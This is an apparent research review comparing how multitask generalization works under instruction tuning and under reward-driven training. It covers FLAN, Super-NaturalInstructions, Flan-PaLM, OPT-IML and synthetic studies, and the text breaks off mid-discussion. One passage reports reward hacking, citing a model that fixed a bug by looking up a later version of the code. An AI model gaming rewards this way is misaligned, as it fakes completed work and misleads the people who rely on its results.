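# Does training on more tasks generalize the same way under rewards as under instruction tuning?

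## Two ways of training on many tasks, and the analogy between them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights step by step to give more probability to the token that actually came next. In later stages, they train it for particular kinds of work, mainly by two methods. In instruction tuning, developers give the model many tasks, each described in words, together with the correct answers. In reward-driven training, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and a score for the outcome determines how its weights change.

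In 2021 and 2022, several research groups found that instruction tuning on more kinds of tasks made models better at tasks they hadn't been trained on. Many people in AI now expect training with rewards on more kinds of tasks to have the same effect, and some also expect it to produce systems that pursue outcomes in general. The expectation is based on an analogy between the two methods.

Instruction tuning and reward-driven training both start from a pretrained model. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) began with a model of 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) that had already been trained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Text on that scale contains many examples of tasks. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) points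 out that many websites simply list trivia questions with answers, which is exactly the data one would use to train question answering. A task that is new to instruction tuning or reward-driven training may therefore be familiar to the model from pretraining.

### Sorting a list under each objective

Take the task of putting numbers in ascending order. For instruction tuning, someone writes a prompt $x$, such as "Sort these numbers from smallest to largest: 9, 4, 7", and pairs it with a target $y$, "4, 7, 9". A few thousand such pairs make a dataset, and the full training set $D$ mixes it with datasets for translation, summarization and so on. Wei and colleagues put theirs together from 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each, most of them different wordings of the same instruction. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$,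 training maximizes

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and the model gets a correction at every position. If the model gives "4, 7, 9" a probability of 0.2, this example contributes log 0.2, about −1.6. Raising the probability to 0.9 raises the contribution to about −0.1. The model never has to produce a sorted list itself during training, because the target is already given and each update makes it more likely.

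Reward-driven training needs an environment: a setting with the actions the model can take, the problems it gets, and a grader that scores its attempts. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built one for sorting out of three parts. A template supplies the wording of the request. A generator fills in random numbers, with longer lists for harder problems. A verifier, meaning a grader that checks answers by a fixed procedure, runs an ordinary sorting program and compares the results. Nobody writes out target answers in advance. If the verifier returns a reward $R(x,y)$ of 1 for a correct list and 0 for anything else, training maximizes

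$$\sum_{x\in D} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over responses that the model itself generates. (Both formulas follow the notation of Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*.) A model that sorts 9, 4, 7 correctly one time in five has an expected reward of 0.2. The training program draws, say, ten attempts, of which about two come out right, and shifts the weights to make those two more likely. An attempt that ends in "4, 9, 7" earns the same zero as one that ends in "9, 9, 9". If all ten fail there is nothing to reinforce, and the common algorithms, which compare attempts within a group, get no signal from ten successes either.

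The two methods are formally similar, which gives the analogy between them a mathematical basis. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives their gradients, the directions in which an update moves the weights. For instruction tuning, the gradient is the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y^{*} \mid x)$ over the given answers $y^{*}$. For rewards, it is the average of $R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the model's own answers. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats supervised training as a special case of reward training, with a fixed dataset in place of the model's attempts and a weight of 1 on every given answer.

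Even in the special case, instruction tuning and reward training behave differently. When the model answers with the sorted list and nothing else, only one response earns the reward, so the expected reward is $\pi(y^{*} \mid x)$. Instruction tuning maximizes the logarithm of this probability, and the gradient of the logarithm is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself. If the right answer has a probability of one in a hundred, the instruction-tuning gradient is a hundred times as large as the expected-reward gradient. Near a probability of 1, the two are about equal. Reward training therefore depends on the model already succeeding sometimes, which is one reason developers usually do supervised training first.

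A bigger difference appears when the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, as current models usually do. A worked solution used as a target trains the model to follow one particular method of sorting the list. With a reward for the final list, the model might instead repeatedly pull out the smallest number, compare neighbours, or use some shortcut that happens to work on the training lists. Zeng and colleagues note that in a Sudoku environment the verifier only has to check the rules, so developers can train on puzzles that they have no efficient way of solving. But leaving the method open can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended work. Barber and Denain heard about this repeatedly when they interviewed 18 people in the industry for an article published by the research group Epoch AI. One example was a model that fixes a software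 bug by looking up a later version of the same code.

The scores are also sparse. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token, whereas a machine-checked task may take thousands or even millions of tokens to produce a single score. This contrast is central to the argument of *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Instruction tuning is like pretraining in this respect.

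### What counts as an unseen task

To find out whether training carries over to new tasks, researchers test the model on held-out tasks, which they keep out of training. They have to decide what counts as a new task, and the score depends on that decision. For a model trained to sort numbers in ascending order, a new task could be a fresh list of numbers, a list ten times as long, sorting in descending order, or putting words in alphabetical order.

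Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from its cluster. Earlier studies had often used a looser standard, calling a task unseen if that particular dataset was absent from training. To test natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, Wei and colleagues trained a model without any inference datasets. They also removed the datasets on recognizing paraphrases, because the two kinds of task are so alike. They had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested.

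Webson and colleagues also had 62 datasets and twelve tasks, and held out four of the tasks, including inference. They call the categories "fuzzy" and say they grouped datasets by format more than by the skill required. They held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to inference. Training on it might have raised the inference score without making the model better at tasks very different from its training tasks. Zeng and colleagues instead held out 50 of their 400 environments at random, which can easily leave environments very similar to the test ones in the training set.

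The number of training tasks has the same problem. According to Webson and colleagues, an earlier project by Mishra and colleagues cut nine datasets into 61 narrow tasks, so those 61 may well be less varied than Webson and colleagues' twelve. Tasks are defined even more loosely in training with rewards. According to Barber and Denain, an imitation of the spreadsheet program Excel might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks inside a fixed environment, where the rules stay the same, from adding environments. In the experiments of *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments. A report that a model trained on "more tasks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the tasks were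 and how the researchers counted them.

### Task-specific heuristics and general steering

Very different mechanisms inside a model can produce a good score on a held-out task. One is a task-specific heuristic, a learned rule that relies on particular features of some tasks and fails on tasks without them.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues deliberately produced a clear case by training a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on arithmetic in a made-up number system. In evaluation problems, the model gets a starting value and a series of steps and must compute the result. In inversion problems, it gets the steps and the result and must recover the starting value. One version of the model first trained only on worked solutions that go through the steps in order. It solved nearly all the short evaluation problems and about 60 to 65% of the short inversion problems. Reward-driven training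 on longer problems of both kinds then improved its evaluation score but barely changed its inversion score. Working forward through the steps is an excellent method for evaluation but a clumsy one for inversion, and rewards alone did not lead the model to a better method.

Another version trained on a mixture of forward and backward solutions, assigned at random. After the same reward-driven training, it got at least 95% right on both kinds of problem. The transcripts show that it had learned to choose whichever of its two known methods suited each problem, and they contain no new method. Someone who saw only the scores might credit the model with a deeper understanding of the number system. This is one small model on one synthetic task, so it does not settle what happens in large systems trained on thousands of tasks, but it shows that a set of heuristics and a rule for choosing among them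 can look like a very broad ability from outside.

General steering is the ability to choose actions that bring about a specified outcome across many unfamiliar settings. Suppose a system has to get a signed contract to a client by Friday, in an office whose software it has never used. It tries email, but the mail server is down, so it prints the contract and books a courier. When the courier cancels, it finds a colleague who is travelling that way. The same system can also get a broken pump running or fill a lecture hall. Its actions have almost nothing in common from one case to the next, except that they lead to the specified outcome.

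### Three claims inside the analogy

The statement that reward-driven training will generalize "like instruction tuning" can mean at least three things.

1. Under rewards too, training on more tasks raises scores on held-out tasks.
2. It does so for the same reason.
3. What the model acquires in this way is general steering.

The evidence for each claim may differ. Researchers can test the first directly by training separate models on, say, ten, a hundred and five hundred environments and giving them all the same held-out test. The claim about reasons is harder to test because it requires knowing why instruction tuning generalizes. Wei and colleagues believed that their model learned to follow instructions as such. Webson and colleagues took no position, because other research had cast doubt on how much the meaning of the instructions matters. We would expect held-out scores to rise whether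 a model was developing a general capacity to steer or collecting heuristics that covered more and more of the test. Only an experiment in which the two would lead to different behaviour can separate them.

One claim can also be true while the other is false in less obvious ways. For example, rewards score outcomes and instruction tuning does not, so rewards might produce general steering through a mechanism that instruction tuning lacks. The claim about steering would then be true, but the claim about a shared reason would be false.

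### Who draws the analogy

Zeng and colleagues explicitly compare the two methods for their reasoning puzzles. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) calls the gains from diverse instruction-tuning tasks "a closely related pattern" to its own results with robots, but notes that the earlier studies used supervised training on fixed datasets.

The better-known version of the analogy compares training on rewards to pretraining. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the comparison in a 2026 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, trained on a narrow range of text and generalized poorly, and that generalization began with GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the internet. He expects training on rewards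 to generalize in the same way as it spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and he considers it "a red herring" to treat the two as different in this respect. That amounts to the first two claims. Patel fairly asked why, if models generalize so well, companies spend so much effort on environments that teach the use of one particular application. Amodei replied that Anthropic builds environments to produce generalization and does not aim to cover every skill. He also said that substantial generalization was already visible, but gave no measurements.

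The most specific forecast is in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, June 2025), an essay about reinforcement learning (RL), or learning from rewards. Before OpenAI's GPT-3, developers got the best results by fine-tuning a model separately for each task, but GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Barnett and colleagues think RL is stuck at the earlier stage, with models that do well in the settings they trained in but quickly get worse outside them. They predict that RL across "thousands of diverse environments" will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

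Barnett and colleagues also estimate how many years of human work the training tasks for this would represent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years to do them without a break. The reward stage used around 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Matching the largest pretraining runs would take about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times more. If the model makes the same number of attempts per problem and passes through the data, the task-time also grows a thousandfold, to about 6,000 years. They give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude, and compare it to the human labour behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V. To get that many tasks, they propose "replication training", in which a model must rebuild existing software so that it behaves exactly like the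 original.

The number is an estimate of the task-time that a very large computing budget would use up. The calculation does not address how much variety a model needs before it generalizes, so it does not support the essay's later claim that robust, task-agnostic performance "required" tens of thousands of years of task experience.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their forecast. They do not know whether future training will use more attempts per problem or more passes, and say there is little data on this. Good tests for replicated software are hard to write, and engineers rarely copy a program exactly. They also doubt that replication training would lead to the full automation of labour, since a model could be a sophisticated programmer and still be poor at management or at planning outside software. They make the first claim with confidence, but their forecast falls well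 short of general steering.

All three writers have a commercial interest in being right. They write for Mechanize, which builds such environments and sells them to the leading AI laboratories, and the essay closes by inviting engineers to apply for jobs building them. This is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere, though not an argument against the forecast. Two months later, the same writers qualified the emphasis on scale in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They argue that tasks generated cheaply in bulk are less informative and that each covers less of what one wants a model to learn. They estimate that, within a year, the computing used on a single task over its whole period of use will cost about $2,400, and conclude that laboratories will do better to pay for quality.

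Published training sets have grown quickly since. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 automatically generated environments with 10,000 tasks, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes reward-driven training on more than 100,000 coding tasks. The low end of the forecast for the number of environments is already within reach. Task-time is further from the forecast. Even if each of those coding tasks would take a person ten hours, together they would take a little over a hundred years.

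## Super-NaturalInstructions and Flan-PaLM: how far the gains continue

To see how much the number of tasks matters, Wei and colleagues trained versions of their instruction-tuned model, FLAN, on up to seven of their twelve clusters. Scores on the held-out tasks were still rising when they added the seventh, and their 62 datasets were too few to show where the rise would end. In 2022, three other groups each assembled between 1,600 and 2,000 tasks, enough to follow the trend much further.

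*SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors through an open call on GitHub. Some of the contributors were students doing a class project. Contributors adapted existing datasets, reused by-products of earlier annotation work, or made up small problems such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task has a definition of about 57 words on average, a few right and wrong answers with explanations, and around 3,100 inputs with accepted outputs. The collection covers 76 types of task and 55 languages.

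Wang and colleagues held out twelve whole task types, which include 119 English tasks, for testing. They also dropped any training task built from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 English tasks to train on.

The answers range from a single label to a rewritten passage, so the researchers needed a score that works for all of them. They chose ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference answer is "detailed observation of stars" and the model writes "it allows observation of distant stars". The longest run of words that appears in both, in order but with gaps allowed, is "observation of stars". Those three words make up half of the model's answer (precision $P = 0.5$) and three quarters of the reference (recall $R = 0.75$). The score combines the two:

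$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = 0.6,$$

or 60 on a scale of 100. For one-word answers, the score is either 100 or 0, so the average is simply the share of correct answers. ROUGE-L is too generous when the right answer looks like the input. A model that should correct a sentence's grammar, for example, scores well by copying the sentence unchanged.

Wang and colleagues made Tk-Instruct by fine-tuning T5, a Google language model, on the training tasks. The 11-billion-parameter version scored 62.0 on the English test tasks, while InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained on human preferences, scored 52.1. Copying the answer from one of the examples in the prompt scores 28.5, and a T5 model trained directly on the test tasks scores 74.3, so Tk-Instruct closed almost three quarters of the gap between copying and direct training. T0, the 11-billion-parameter model that Sanh, Webson and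 colleagues trained for *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, scored only 32.3, barely more than T5 without any instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that T0 was trained on a very different style of prompt. If so, its low score is weak evidence of how well it could do the tasks themselves.

### Tasks, examples and parameters

Each new task usually comes with new examples, so a model trained on more tasks often trains for longer too. Any improvement could then come from the extra training rather than the variety of tasks. The difference matters in practice because more examples of an existing task are usually much easier to get than a new kind of task. Wang and colleagues therefore varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately, using the T5 model with 3 billion parameters.

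Super-NaturalInstructions found that the score rose log-linearly with the number of randomly chosen training tasks, meaning that each doubling added about the same number of points. The model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and 54.3 with all 757, a gain of 5.9 points over about 2.6 doublings, or 2.3 points per doubling. Each doubling takes twice as many new tasks as the one before, so the next one after 757 would take another 757. If the 11-billion-parameter model gained at the same rate, it would need roughly 30,000 tasks to match the T5 model that trained directly on the test tasks.

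More examples per task helped much less. The score stopped rising at 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 across the 757 tasks, a small fraction of those available. Super-NaturalInstructions warns that examples beyond that point lengthen training and risk overfitting to the training tasks.

The score also rose log-linearly with model size across five sizes of T5, which contradicts an earlier claim by Xu and colleagues that size has little effect once the number of tasks is very large. Wang and colleagues then compared the two curves to see how far more tasks could make up for fewer parameters. T5-large, with roughly 0.8 billion parameters, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128, so six times as many tasks made up for a model about a quarter of the size. This is one comparison within one family of models, and there is no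 reason to expect the same ratio elsewhere.

One weakness of the task curve is that Wang and colleagues trained their smaller models for two passes through the data, so runs with more tasks also had more updates. *SMART* (Renduchintala, Bhatia and Ramakrishnan, 2024) fixed the total number of examples and spread them over between 8 and 1,840 tasks, using Meta's Llama-2-7B. With ordinary sampling, scores rose steadily as the number of tasks grew, though by less and less. At the smallest total, 25,000 examples, the largest mixture had only about 14 examples per task. Spreading the examples this thinly was still better than concentrating them on a few randomly chosen tasks, and the advantage cannot come from extra data because the total was fixed.

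*The CoT Collection* (2023) makes a more extreme comparison, using training data that includes written-out reasoning. A model trained on 10,000 examples from 1,060 tasks (about nine per task) did better on a set of hard problems than one trained on 180,000 examples from nine tasks (20,000 per task). But the nine tasks came from existing datasets and the 1,060 from a new collection, so the examples may also have differed in quality.

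### Flan-PaLM and its 1,836 tasks

Most of the tasks that Renduchintala and colleagues used came from a collection assembled at Google. In October 2022, Chung and colleagues there introduced Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM model with instruction tuning on 1,836 tasks, and did the same with T5. Their main tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, 23 difficult tasks on which PaLM had done worse than people. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, list the scores before and after tuning:

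| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | BIG-Bench Hard before | BIG-Bench Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 25.9 | 54.9 | 29.5 | 45.3 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 55.1 | 59.6 | 37.4 | 47.5 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 71.3 | 73.5 | 49.1 | 57.9 |

Training on all 1,836 tasks raised the largest model's MMLU score by 2.2 points. Unless the score rose and then fell along the way, most of the tasks must have contributed almost nothing. T5 gained 29 points, but it started at about the level of random guessing among four options, so some of the gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. The largest model had more room to improve on BIG-Bench Hard, where it gained almost nine points.

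*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that performance under instruction tuning typically rises with the number of tasks until it reaches a saturation point. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) speculates that this happens because a certain number of representative tasks may already supply most of what the model can learn from instruction tuning.

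The gains for T5 models did not level off as clearly. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of Chung and colleagues' tasks, from eight tasks up to the full set. MMLU scores rose log-linearly with the number of tasks, and every size except the smallest did best with all of them. On eight tasks that were always in the training set, scores instead peaked at around 200 training tasks and then fell, though larger models peaked later and lost less. So even within one set of runs, the best number of tasks depended on the model's size and on whether the test tasks were new to it.

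Longpre and colleagues caution against concluding that adding more tasks would keep helping, because their curve counts every task equally. About 1,550 of the 1,836 tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions. When they gave each source equal weight and then left that one out, the MMLU score fell from 47.3 to 46.8. Leaving out the much smaller group of tasks taken from T0's training data lowered the score by 2.6 points. They also trained separate 3-billion-parameter models on individual collections. The model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, with around 1,600 tasks, scored 35.6 on MMLU without examples in the prompt, while the model trained on the 62 datasets of the original FLAN scored 41.4. Iyer and colleagues also found that adding Super-NaturalInstructions data had limited benefits for held-out tasks, and they think its unusual input format may be the reason.

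Some of the useful variety took little work to add. Longpre and colleagues inverted existing tasks, so that a model that learned to answer questions also learned to write a question for a given answer. Without these inverted tasks, the MMLU score dropped from 50.3 to 41.7, while the score on familiar tasks stayed the same. The inverted tasks use the same data as the originals, so the gain must come from the different work the model had to do on that data.

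This matters for forecasts of reward-driven training that count environments, as Barnett and colleagues' forecast does. If a source with 1,550 tasks can matter less than one with a few dozen, a thousand environments from a single generator may well be less useful than sixty from different sources.

### OPT-IML: new categories, new datasets, new instances

Iyer and colleagues built the largest of the three collections, merging eight existing ones into 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories. They used it to tune OPT, a family of models from Meta, and tested three kinds of generalization separately:

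- **New categories:** no task of this kind was in training. Examples are word analogies and judging cause and effect.
- **New datasets:** training included the category but not this dataset, such as a new set of reading-comprehension questions.
- **New instances:** training included the dataset, and the test uses fresh examples from it.

The same text can appear in several datasets, so a test task may be less new than it seems. Iyer and colleagues used a program to search for shared sequences of 13 words, then checked about 14,000 suspicious pairs of training and test tasks by hand.

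Each run trained an OPT model with 30 billion parameters for 2,000 steps on between 16 and 1,531 tasks, so adding tasks increased variety but not the amount of training. The table averages the published category scores for prompts that contain an instruction but no examples. Most of the scores are ROUGE-L, and a few are accuracies.

| Training tasks | New categories | New datasets | New instances |
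|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.4 | 14.9 | 44.0 |
| 64 | 40.0 | 21.1 | 45.1 |
| 256 | 46.1 | 26.9 | 44.4 |
| 1,024 | 53.5 | 37.1 | 44.9 |
| 1,531 | 54.5 | 37.3 | 44.2 |

Training on more tasks made no real difference on new examples from the training datasets, because even the smallest training set included those datasets. On the two harder tests, it raised scores by about 20 points. A study that tested only new examples from the training datasets would have missed this gain.

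For new categories, going from 16 tasks to 64 is two doublings and adds 5.7 points, or 2.8 per doubling. Going from 256 to 1,024 is also two doublings and adds 3.7 points per doubling. The last step, from 1,024 to 1,531, is only 0.58 of a doubling ($\log_2(1531/1024)$) and adds one point, or 1.7 per doubling. For new datasets, the gain per doubling is 3.1 points at the start, 5.1 in the middle and 0.3 at the end.

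The decline looks much steeper when counted per task. Each of the 48 tasks added in the first step raised the score on new categories by about 0.12 points, and each of the 507 added in the last step raised it by about 0.002, some sixty times less. Most of this drop follows from the log-linear shape alone. A curve that gained 2.8 points with every doubling would show a drop of similar size, because each doubling takes twice as many tasks as the one before. "Diminishing returns" in instruction tuning may refer to this falling gain per task, or it may mean that the gain per doubling is itself shrinking. The OPT-IML results show the first clearly, but the only evidence for the second is the final step, which is short and noisy. The score on stereotype detection, one of the four new categories, varied between 48 and 60 when Iyer and colleagues changed only the cap on examples per dataset, which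 is enough to shift the four-category average by three points.

With five examples in the prompt, the curve starts higher and flattens sooner. The average for new categories was 61.3 after 16 training tasks, reached 72.7 at 1,024 and fell to 70.7 at 1,531. On cause and effect, the model trained on 16 tasks scored 17.1 from an instruction alone and 50.3 with five examples. The model trained on 1,531 tasks scored 62.1 from an instruction alone and 59.6 with five examples. Adding five examples to the prompt therefore gave the 16-task model about three-quarters of the improvement that came from training on some 1,500 more tasks. This suggests that the 16-task model could already do much of the task but needed examples to produce the right kind of answer.

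Iyer and colleagues also varied the number of categories, beginning with the largest. Training on only the top four, which contain 673 tasks, did nearly as well on new categories as training on all 93, with an average of 52.4 against 54.5. This is some evidence against the view that breadth of categories is what matters, although categories such as question answering are very broad themselves.

Models tuned on largely the same tasks can score quite differently. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 94% of OPT-IML's tasks are also in the Flan collection. Yet the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, tuned on all 1,991 OPT-IML tasks, scored 47.1 on MMLU with five examples, while the 11-billion-parameter T5 model tuned on Flan scored 54.9. Iyer and colleagues point out that OPT was pretrained on 180 billion tokens and T5 on a trillion, and that the models and tuning methods also differed.

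### From counting tasks to choosing them

The 2022 curves come from models that are now several generations old and were trained on whatever tasks were available. Researchers have since paid more attention to choosing which examples to train on when the budget is fixed.

Besides sampling tasks at random, Renduchintala and colleagues tried picking them by how much each one adds to the training set. They turn every prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, average these lists for each task, and use the averages to measure how similar the tasks are. They then build the training set one task at a time, each time adding the task that best represents the rest of the collection without repeating what the set already contains. A task adds less as the set grows, because the set already covers more of what the task offers.

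With 16 tasks chosen this way and 200,000 examples, Llama-2-7B reached about 97% of the score it got from training on the whole collection of 17.6 million examples, a loss of around a point and a half. Adding more tasks while keeping the total at 200,000 examples made the score slightly worse. So scores may rise steadily with random tasks largely because it takes many draws to include the useful ones. However, the method doesn't give the best number of tasks in advance, and its advantage depends on the model. With Mistral-7B, a stronger model of the same size, all the ways of mixing tasks scored within a point of one another at 200,000 examples.

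*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a split between researchers who want more instruction data and those who prefer a small set of very good examples. The second group believes that a model gets nearly all its abilities from pretraining, so instruction tuning needs to do little more than bring them out. Both sides agree that the data should be varied. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) notes that a larger instruction set often fails to give a better model. It finds that the set's coverage (how many kinds of task and subject it includes) and the depth of information in its examples together predict the model's loss on held-out data well.

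*ADAPT* (2025) studies how to divide a fixed budget of training tokens among a fixed set of tasks, the 20 largest task types in Super-NaturalInstructions. During training, the method shifts the budget between types, giving the most tokens to those where the model does worst on validation examples.

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested what "quality" might mean for a single example rather than varying the number of tasks. They ranked examples by one simple measure at a time, split them into low, middle and high groups with about the same amount of text, and trained a model on each group. A high response ratio, meaning that the answer makes up much of the example's text, was the most reliable predictor of a good result. This fits how instruction tuning usually works, since the model typically learns to predict only the answer.

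The number of available tasks is no longer much of a limit. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes about 18 million instruction templates, nearly 10,000 times the number of tasks used to train Flan-PaLM. A program matches the templates to ordinary documents to produce training examples, and no template accounts for more than 0.09% of the results. But the number of different templates in use grows slowly, as the number of documents to the power of 0.24, so doubling the documents adds only 18% more templates. Many of the templates must also be much more alike than translation and summarization are, so the 18 million can't be compared directly with the task counts of 2022.

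*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) compares two ways to expand training data made up of a model's own attempts at using software tools: generating more tasks and collecting more attempts at each task. With few tasks, more attempts raised success on the training tasks but not on the test. Extra attempts steadily raised the test score only when there were 800 tasks.

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) separates these influences in a setting small enough to control completely. It trains small networks on one to sixteen tasks with whole numbers and tests them on tasks such as finding the number before a given one. In some runs, the researchers remove the most closely related training task, finding the number after, to see whether variety still helps without it. In another, they double the training length for sixteen tasks so that the network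 practises each task as much as it would with eight.

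## What the added tasks taught: controlled tests of instruction tuning

The curves from 2022 show held-out scores rising with the number of training tasks. The models may have learned new skills, become better at using written instructions, or learned only what an answer should look like, for example that a question about entailment calls for "yes" or "no" rather than another paragraph of text. The reason matters for reward training because developers usually instruction-tune a model first, so it already knows the common answer formats. If the added tasks mostly taught formats, adding reward environments would repeat little of that gain, but if variety made models switch from memorized cases to a general procedure, the same switch could happen under rewards.

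### Rewriting strings with unfamiliar rules

Real instruction data makes these explanations hard to separate, partly because a pretrained model may have already seen any of the tasks. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) avoided this problem in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* by training small networks from scratch on an artificial task. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model must apply it to the leftmost match in the input. Given the rule ss → tr and the input "mississippi", it should replace only the first "ss" and return "mitrissippi". In most of the experiments, the inputs were 50 letters long and the patterns were 20.

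Zhang and colleagues fixed the training set at a million examples and varied the number of rules ($I$) and the number of inputs per rule ($S$), keeping $I \times S = 10^6$. A network trained on 100 rules had 10,000 examples of each, while one trained on 100,000 rules had only ten. They tested the networks on 100,000 examples whose rules were not in the training set. Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized to new rules, however many examples of each they had, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did. Generalization changed sharply at around 400 rules.

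There are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible patterns of 20 letters, so 400 rules cover practically none of them. Plausibly, a network can memorize what to do for each rule when there are few, but does better by learning the general search-and-replace procedure when there are many. Zhang and colleagues don't offer a theory of why the change occurs where it does.

They then added cases in which the rule does not apply and the model should return the input unchanged. Networks trained on few rules copied every input. If half the test cases were of this kind, such a network would score 50% without replacing anything. Correct replacements again appeared only at around 400 rules.

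The distribution of examples across rules mattered mainly near the threshold. When a few of the 1,000 rules made up most of the training set, accuracy on new rules fell steeply, probably because too few rules still had enough examples. The same imbalance reduced accuracy little for networks trained on 10,000 rules or more.

The rules also had to differ in kind. In another experiment, every pattern came from one of three families: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated blocks (abcabc) or mirrored blocks (abccba and so on). Networks trained on a single family with many repetitions scored zero on patterns with fewer repetitions, and combining the first two families did not help. Networks trained on all three generalized, even to patterns with no such structure, but 500 rules were no longer enough. A longer version of the work, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton,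 2024), reports high accuracy with 5,000 rules.

The threshold of 400 is therefore specific to one set-up. It also moves with the variety of the inputs. The table gives accuracy on new rules when the pattern occurs between one and 20 times in each test input:

| Occurrences of the pattern in training inputs | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
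| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

These networks had no pretraining, so any ability to apply a new rule came from the varied examples. This is the clearest evidence that diverse training data can teach a model a new ability. But the rules are arguably not separate tasks, since they all require the same operation. The experiment could equally be described as a single task with two inputs, the rule and the string. Described that way, it shows that a network needs variety in both inputs to learn the operation. It does not show that learning to translate helps a model summarize.

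Experiments with pretrained models come a little closer to ordinary instruction tuning. Llama-2-7B can already replace strings, so Zhang and colleagues made it encrypt the replacement by shifting each letter along the alphabet. If the instruction is to replace "cat" with "dog" and shift by one, "cat" becomes "eph". After fine-tuning on a small number of instructions, the model handled only cases where nothing needed replacing. With more instructions, it learned the full operation. In *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), the model has to apply algebraic identities, such as $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, inside longer expressions. With the training set fixed at 50,000 examples, Mistral-7B did better on unseen identities when it had trained on more identities. *Only-IF* also reports that adding instructions unrelated to programming improved models that write code, which is a better test of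 transfer between different kinds of work.

Other researchers have found a similar switch in networks that work out a task from examples in the prompt. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task is a linear function represented by a direction in space, and training covers a cap of directions around one pole. Networks trained on a small cap learned a specialized solution that failed on the opposite side. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from the pole, they learned a solution that worked in every direction, and this threshold hardly depended on the number of dimensions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) derives a related result for tasks built from shared and distinct components. The network first learns what the tasks have in common, then learns the rest much faster, and can then solve tasks that had zero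 probability in training.

The curves for natural tasks are smooth and roughly log-linear, with no sharp threshold. But they average over many test tasks, and an average can rise smoothly even if each task has a sharp threshold at a different point. It is unclear whether this happens in practice.

### Training with stripped and misleading instructions

If instruction tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, tuning on bad instructions should work less well. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this on Super-NaturalInstructions with a T5 model of 770 million parameters. In one experiment, they simplified the task definitions, keeping only the list of possible labels for classification tasks and removing the definition for tasks that called for free text. In a separate experiment, they kept the definitions but gave the model misleading examples,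 whose answers were in the right format but wrong.

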